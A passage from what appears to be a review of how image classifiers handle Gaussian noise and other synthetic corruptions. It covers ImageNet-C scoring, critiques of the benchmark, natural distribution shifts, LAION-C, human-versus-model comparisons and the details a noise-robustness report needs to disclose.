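| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

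Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images at five severities each, producing 75 versions of every image. Where possible, they also varied the corruption within a severity. For example, each image gets its own fog pattern.

The mean corruption error, mCE, is the plain average of the 15 corruption errors:

mCE = (1/15) Σ CE_c, summed over the corruptions c.

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages the corruption errors (CEs) for 15 types of corruption, so reducing the CE for Gaussian noise by 30 points lowers the mCE by only 2. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is the average of CEs ranging from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass.

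Under the benchmark's rules, researchers may train on ImageNet and any other images, but they are discouraged from training on the 15 test corruptions and should say so clearly if they do. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four extra corruptions for tuning a method: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The rules explicitly allow training on other distortions, including uniform noise, which looks much like Gaussian noise.

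### What a noise score says about the other 14

For networks trained only on clean images, the CE for Gaussian noise is a good guide to the mean CE of the other 14 corruptions. The correlation between the two is 0.99 across the seven networks in the 2019 results (calculated from the published table). Part of this is general accuracy, since a better network makes fewer mistakes on everything. But ResNet-18 has a lower CE than VGG-11 on all 15 corruptions, even though their clean errors are nearly the same (30.2% and 31.0%). The difference is 10 points for Gaussian noise, and for the others it ranges from 2 points on zoom blur to 27 on pixelation.

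The noise score is much less useful for predicting performance on a single corruption. VGG-19 and ResNet-18 are only 2 points apart on Gaussian noise but 22 apart on pixelation, and VGG-19 does better on fog. Only shot noise stays within 2 points of Gaussian noise for every network.

A design can also handle noise especially well without having a much lower mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested two networks that process an image at several resolutions, a Multigrid network and an MSDNet, both with a clean error of 24.6%. The Multigrid network was noticeably better under noise, but the mCEs were almost equal, at 73.3 and 73.6, presumably because it lost most of its advantage on the other corruptions.

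Gaussian noise may no longer be harder than the average corruption for newer networks. It was harder for ResNet-50 (29.1% accuracy, against an average of 39.2% over all 15 corruptions), but apparently not for ConvNeXt-B at the highest severity (48.0% against 45.6%).

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, object to the mix of corruptions in ImageNet-C. They trained copies of ResNet-18 on five broad ImageNet classes, each copy with either Gaussian, salt-and-pepper or speckle noise. Each copy kept 96 to 99% of its clean accuracy under the two kinds of noise it hadn't seen, compared with 79 to 87% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Robustness to different blurs overlapped in a similar way. On this view, ImageNet-C measures much the same ability repeatedly with its three noises and four blurs, and leaves out occlusion,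 translation and rotation. Geirhos et al. (2018) found far less transfer between noise types, so the overlap may depend on the training and the strength of the noise.

### The case for varied synthetic corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich argue that better scores on ImageNet-C should indicate general robustness because its corruptions are numerous and diverse. Supporting this argument requires evidence from images without artificial corruptions.

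*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) reports that training with DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) by more than 23 points and the error on ImageNet-R by more than 10 percentage points. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 images of objects from 200 ImageNet classes in forms such as cartoons, sculptures and tattoos, so its images differ from ordinary photos in ways that have little in common with noise or blur.

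This is good evidence about one combination of training methods, but other methods with a better mCE may not all do as well, and one aimed at noise probably would not.

### Training that resembles the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that much of the progress on ImageNet-C comes from training on distortions that happen to resemble the test corruptions. Leaving the exact test corruptions out of training doesn't prevent this, because other distortions can look similar. For example, superimposing shifted copies of a photograph produces something like motion blur.

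They describe a distortion t by F(t), the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a network trained without special distortions. The minimal sample distance between a training scheme and a test corruption is then

d = min ‖F(a) − F̄‖,

where a runs over 100,000 distortions sampled from the training scheme and F̄ is the average of F over samples of the corruption. The formula uses the nearest sample because networks can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

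They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine basic transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Unexpectedly, frosted-glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, acted more like noise than like blur, so some of a noise-trained network's improvement on "blur" may be robustness to noise.

To test whether the gains carry over to other corruptions, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar. They designed 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that ordinary training gives about the same error on both benchmarks. The table shows their results for ResNet-50. The last three columns are calculated from the published errors.

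| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar (points) | Share of gain kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65 |
| Stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13 |
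| Learned noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth of its gain, while AugMix keeps more than half. Mintun and colleagues emphasise the rise in error from one benchmark to the other, which is 7.3 points both for Patch Gaussian and for DeepAugment with AugMix. The share of the gain kept is a fairer measure, because DeepAugment with AugMix started with a much larger gain and is still the best on both benchmarks.

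The learned-noise network shows how narrow the benefit of noise training can be. Its error on the new corruption most like ordinary noise, blue noise, fell from 68.6% to 35.8%, and this one corruption accounts for 3.3 of its 3.8 points of improvement. It did worse than the ordinary network on six of the other nine. (It is a downloaded network with somewhat different training settings, which could explain the smaller differences.)

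To check whether the new corruptions are simply harder, Mintun and colleagues tested five networks that don't owe their robustness mainly to distorted training images, including a vision transformer and a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on a very large collection of images. The networks' errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points, with no consistent rise. The results therefore support the criticism as it applies to noise training in particular, while broad training schemes seem to produce some robustness that isn't specific to the benchmark.

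### Natural changes in photographs

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions used synthetic distortions, and others used new, unaltered images, such as those in ImageNetV2, which were collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

More accurate models tend to do better on any new test, so Taori and colleagues subtract what a model's clean accuracy would predict. If acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard images and acc₂ its accuracy on the new ones, its effective robustness is

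ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where β is a curve fitted to 78 models without any special robustness training. A model on the curve has ρ = 0. They also report relative robustness, the change in acc₂ compared with the same model before the special training, because a method could raise ρ while making accuracy worse on both sets.

Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so a linear fit would explain about 6% of the variation. Taori and colleagues conclude that an average over many synthetic corruptions does not measure general robustness.

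However, results on ImageNetV2 varied very little once clean accuracy was taken into account. Clean accuracy predicted the ordinary models' results almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding), and even a model trained with 300 million extra images was only 1.1 points above the curve. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs much like the originals, so resistance to noise may not be needed there. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence of how noise-resistant models would perform on photographs taken in the dark.

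Results on other natural images were less negative. On YTBB-Robust, a set of video frames, a ResNet-50 trained with Gaussian noise had an effective robustness of 3.6 points and a relative robustness of 4.0, but the set has only 2,530 images and the benefit was not consistent across the other natural tests. On ImageNet-R, Taori and colleagues found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment with AugMix, so better clean accuracy does not fully explain the improvement Basart reports.

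Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness to a synthetic corruption carries over only to natural images that resemble it, which would reconcile these findings. They didn't test this on natural images, but it fits the difference between ImageNetV2 and video frames, which often have blur and compression artifacts.

### Web-scale training data

Another problem is that many newer models were trained on hundreds of millions of unfiltered web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that this training already included noise, blur and compression, so a good score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that a model can handle unfamiliar distortions. When they searched LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, for the names of the corruptions and related terms, they quickly found pictures with similar faults.

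The LAION-C benchmark uses six artificial distortions that should be rare on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with small stickers. The others are digital glitches, bent vertical lines, overlapping geometric shapes and a checkerboard of changed brightness. The benchmark has 16 broad classes with 273 photographs each, and every distortion has five levels of intensity.

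To compare how unfamiliar the two benchmarks are, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. Models were also much less accurate on LAION-C, but that is weak evidence of unfamiliarity, since a distortion can also be hard because it destroys the picture. At the top level, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and a vision transformer fine-tuned on the distortions still reached only 14.3% accuracy. But fine-tuning raised its average accuracy on vertical lines from 51.2% to 93.6%, so the difficulty of that distortion came largely from unfamiliarity.

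Finding noisy pictures on the web doesn't show that they made a model robust to noise. The impulse-noise experiment of Mintun and colleagues suggests that even a small share of such pictures could be enough to do so. But in the survey by Kim and colleagues, a CLIP model trained on web images was over seven points less accurate under heavy Gaussian noise than a supervised model with about the same clean accuracy. Training on web images evidently doesn't guarantee robustness at those noise levels, perhaps because photographs that noisy are rare.

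Model rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C still agree fairly well. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's τ was 0.66, so about 83% of pairs of models come in the same order on both benchmarks (ignoring ties). Li and colleagues also interpret the best models' strong results on LAION-C as a sign of real progress in handling unexpected images. Their study is therefore stronger evidence against ImageNet-C as a test of unfamiliar images than against the claim that models have improved. For someone who only wants to know how a classifier performs at σ = 0.2, exposure to noise during training isn't a flaw, as long as the report discloses the training data.

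### People and networks

In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), Dodge and Karam compared how accurately people and deep neural networks classify images with several levels of Gaussian noise or blur. People were more accurate under both. A follow-up, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), describes the earlier test as using a subset of ImageNet and participants recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Such participants use their own screens, so the experimenter has little control over brightness and viewing distance, which affect how visible the noise is.

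Hendrycks and Dietterich report that people in that study outperformed even networks fine-tuned on the same noise or blur. In Geirhos's 2018 study, by contrast, networks trained on a distortion outperformed people on it. The studies used different classes, networks and training, any of which could account for the disagreement.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared people and models on 17 sets of distorted images and found that the best models now matched or exceeded human accuracy. These models still made different mistakes from people, although the difference was shrinking in some cases for models trained on very large datasets.

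In Li and colleagues' experiment, nineteen students with normal or corrected vision sat in a dark cabin, with a chin rest 65 cm from the monitor. Each photograph filled 5 degrees of the visual field for 2.5 seconds, and the participant then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The experiment had 11,400 trials, and participants received small payments for high accuracy. The table gives accuracy on LAION-C over all five levels.

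| Distortion | Best person (%) | Average person (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0 | 50.8 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | 55.3 | 43.6 | 58.2 |
| Glitches | 78.7 | 71.0 | 78.2 |
| Brightness checkerboard | 63.4 | 53.1 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4 | 34.3 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 35.7 | 29.1 | 53.4 |

The best single model, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5%, and a ResNet-50 reached 19.9%. The best human result was 55.2%, which combines the top scorers on different distortions because each participant saw only two of the six. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024 that have since been replaced, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of the images.

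Much of the models' lead comes from pictures in which the object is mostly hidden. Li and colleagues think the models use what remains of the background. A higher score therefore doesn't mean that a model recognizes the object as a person does. As with noisy images, it is unclear which parts of the picture the model relies on.

They also measured whether people and models fail on the same images. Error consistency is

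κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. If a person and a model are each right 80% of the time, p_e is 0.68. If they agree on 80% of the images, κ is 0.375. The values on LAION-C were mostly between 0.15 and 0.45, about the same as in earlier work with older models.

None of the six distortions is Gaussian noise, so the evidence that the best models have caught up with people is good for distorted images in general but indirect for Gaussian noise. People's accuracy also can't be compared with scores on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, because they chose among 16 icons and would be right 6.25% of the time by guessing.

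### Two results for ResNet-18

Laugros and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-18 keeps 81% of its clean accuracy under Gaussian noise, while the 2019 results on ImageNet-C imply 33%. The architecture, kind of noise and summary measure are the same in both cases.

| | Laugros and colleagues | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accuracy retained (%) | 81 | 33 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 83 | 69.8 |
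| Noisy accuracy (%) | 67 | 22.9 |
| Classes | 5 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy of guessing (%) | 20 | 0.1 |
| Training | From scratch on the five classes | On all of ImageNet |
| Noise range | From the first loss of accuracy until the noise disturbs human viewers | σ = 0.08 to 0.38 |

Guessing explains only a little of the gap. If we subtract chance accuracy from both the clean and the noisy accuracy, the retained shares become 75% and 33%. The broad classes probably explain more, because a network that confuses one terrier breed with another still classifies the image correctly as "dog". The range used by Laugros and colleagues also starts with noise that barely reduces accuracy, which raises the average.

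An experimenter could separate these causes by testing the 1,000-class ResNet-18 at both ranges of noise and scoring its predictions both as they are and merged into the five broad classes. The two figures don't conflict, and without such a test they don't show that one ResNet-18 is more robust than the other.

Whether noisy images are stored as files or generated in memory can affect accuracy, even when the network, classes and nominal σ are the same. ResNet-50's average accuracy under Gaussian noise was 29.1% on the stored ImageNet-C files and 44.9% with noise that Yin and colleagues generated in memory. Taori and colleagues tested both stored and in-memory versions of each corruption because earlier work had found that JPEG compression affected results.

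Differences in units can also make results look further apart than they are. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7% for ResNet-50, while Mintun and colleagues report an error of 58.1%. Dividing by AlexNet's errors, as mCE does, accounts for 15.9 of the 18.6 points between these figures, since the plain error on the stored images is 60.8%. The remaining 2.7 points are about what we would expect if compression raised the error only on the three noise corruptions, each by as much as it seems to for Gaussian noise (3 × 15.8 / 15 ≈ 3.2), though the two networks were also trained slightly differently.

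### What a report should disclose

A reader needs the following details to reproduce a noise result or compare it with another.

| Detail | Reason |
|---|---|
| σ at every level, the pixel scale, and whether the noise is independent in each colour channel | A σ of 0.1 in normalised units is only about 0.023 on the 0 to 1 scale |
| The order of resizing, cropping, adding noise, clipping and rounding, with the final image size | Resizing after adding the noise weakens it |
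| Stored files or fresh noise, with the version, file format, seed and number of draws | ResNet-50's noisy accuracy differed by almost 16 points |
| The exact weights, the training images and every distortion used in training | Training noise can resemble the test noise without being identical to it |
| Any adaptation during the test, with batch size and image order | Adaptation lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 |
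| The classes, the number of images and how the researchers chose them | Broad classes hide many errors, and using only correctly classified images leaves out fragile ones |
| Clean accuracy and accuracy at every noise level, separate from any average over corruptions | An mCE can't be converted back into a score for Gaussian noise |
| For flips, the prediction used as the reference | Two noisy copies can disagree more or less often than a clean and a noisy one |
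| For saliency maps, the method, layer, target class, similarity measure and baseline | Changing the target class alone can change the map |

Publishing the predicted class for every image and noise draw also helps. Others can then calculate prediction flips, merge classes, compare two networks image by image, or measure error consistency between the classifier and people, without running the classifier again.
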